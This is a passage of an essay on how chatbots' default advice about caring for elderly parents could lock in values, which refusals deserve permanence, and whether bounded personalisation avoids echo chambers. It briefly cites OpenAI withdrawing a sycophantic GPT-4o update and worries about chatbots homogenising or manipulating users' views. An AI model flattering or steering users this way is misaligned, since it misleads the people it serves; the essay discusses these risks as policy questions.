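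Suppose that paid care does leave old people lonelier. While families still choose different kinds of care, someone will notice that a neighbour's mother, who lives with her son, is doing better. If nearly everyone has followed the same advice, loneliness looks like part of being old. The people harmed may also be unable to point out the mistake. Someone with advanced dementia, for example, can't organise a protest or rate a chatbot's reply. *Convergence and Compromise* observes that much moral progress came from groups that campaigned for themselves, and warns that some victims can't do this.

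A chatbot's default advice about elderly care is far from the permanent lock-in that worries MacAskill. Defaults can be reversed, as when OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* argues that MacAskill treats technology as the cause of lock-in and ignores the institutions that keep a society diverse. Churches, doctors and relatives will presumably go on disagreeing about how to care for elderly parents, and care laws will presumably still differ, whatever a chatbot recommends. Even in the formal lock-in model, beliefs lock in only if trust between the AI and its users is high enough.

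A company can change its chatbot's advice overnight, but a generation that has bought one-bedroom flats and never seen anyone nurse a parent at home can't change its habits as fast. The lock-in argument depends on how much the chatbot's advice influences people compared with everyone else's, and on how quickly the old variety would return if the advice changed.

### Norms worth fixing

Some refusals are worth making permanent across all chatbots, such as refusing to help a son beat his mother or empty her bank account. Sutrop (2020), in *Challenges of Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, argues that people can identify some answers to moral problems as wrong even if there is no single best answer, and that value alignment should start with those wrong answers. A company that followed this would fix a short list of refusals and allow a wide range of acceptable advice.

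Borderline cases on the list are harder to decide. If a mother with dementia wanders out at night, some families and nurses would call a locked front door protection, while others would call it imprisonment. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them, and quotes Thomas Jefferson's view that every law naturally lapses after 19 years. An AI company could treat its model's refusal to help with a beating as permanent, but review its rule on locked doors every few years.

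Keeping questions open also favors some values over others. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, objects that MacAskill wants the future to have open-minded, exploratory values without asking anyone's consent, and that real pluralism means tolerating people who are closed-minded and morally cautious. Suppose a daughter thinks scripture has settled her duty to her mother and doesn't want to explore the matter. A chatbot that keeps inviting her to reconsider is pushing open-mindedness, which is itself a value. The same objection applies if a company makes her take the test of reflective endorsement.

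### One shared echo chamber or many private ones

Personalisation seems to offer a solution, since the dutiful daughter and the exhausted one could each get advice that suits her. Gârbacea argues that it helps people with minority preferences without making the majority worse off. A personalised chatbot might manipulate people, but Gârbacea argues that a single model for everyone does so too, by making them alike, and cites a study in which prolonged use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions.

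Gârbacea takes the dangers seriously. People may hear only what confirms their views, the public may lose a common set of facts, and a person may become locked into her present values because the chatbot makes them so comfortable. The proposed solution is "bounded personalization":

| What the chatbot is adapting | How far it may adapt |
|---|---|
| Tone, length, format, level of expertise | Freely |
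| Value-laden or emotionally charged advice | With transparency, user control and safeguards against reinforcing harmful patterns |
| Facts, safety information, anything that harms other people | Not at all |

The boundary is meant to separate behaviour that mainly affects the user from behaviour that affects others. Advice about the mother affects the daughter, because it is emotionally charged and draws on her deepest values, but it also affects the mother, who is the one moving house.

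Suppose the daughter has a brother, and each of them asks a personalised chatbot. His recommends a care home because it has learned from his clicks that he trusts professionals, while hers suggests the spare room because it has learned that she values family duty. Both arrive at the family meeting more certain than before. A shared default would at least have given them the same advice to argue over. This is Qiu and colleagues' echo-chamber objection applied to one family.

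Still, many small echo chambers preserve differences between people that a single large one could erase. Some families would go on taking parents in, and others could see how it went. A mistake in one chamber also need not be repeated in the others. This is an advantage for Mill's purposes and for avoiding shared errors, provided that people in different chambers still meet. Strangers with different politics may not meet, since they don't have to as siblings do. Personalisation could worsen the problem of adaptive preferences, because the daughter's chatbot would keep learning from wants it had encouraged. The benefit may also be modest, as it was for PRISM's returning participants.

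Gârbacea suggests satisfying each user's preferences as far as possible while guaranteeing some exposure to other views. For example, the chatbot could give each sibling the same facts about their mother's falls, her wishes and the cost of care, along with the best case for the option that sibling was inclined to reject. The tone and religious language could still differ. This approach would fail if people skipped the part they disagreed with, or stopped using a chatbot that kept including it. A company could test this by randomly giving some families this version and others a fully personalised one, then asking several months later whether they had agreed on a plan and how the mother was.
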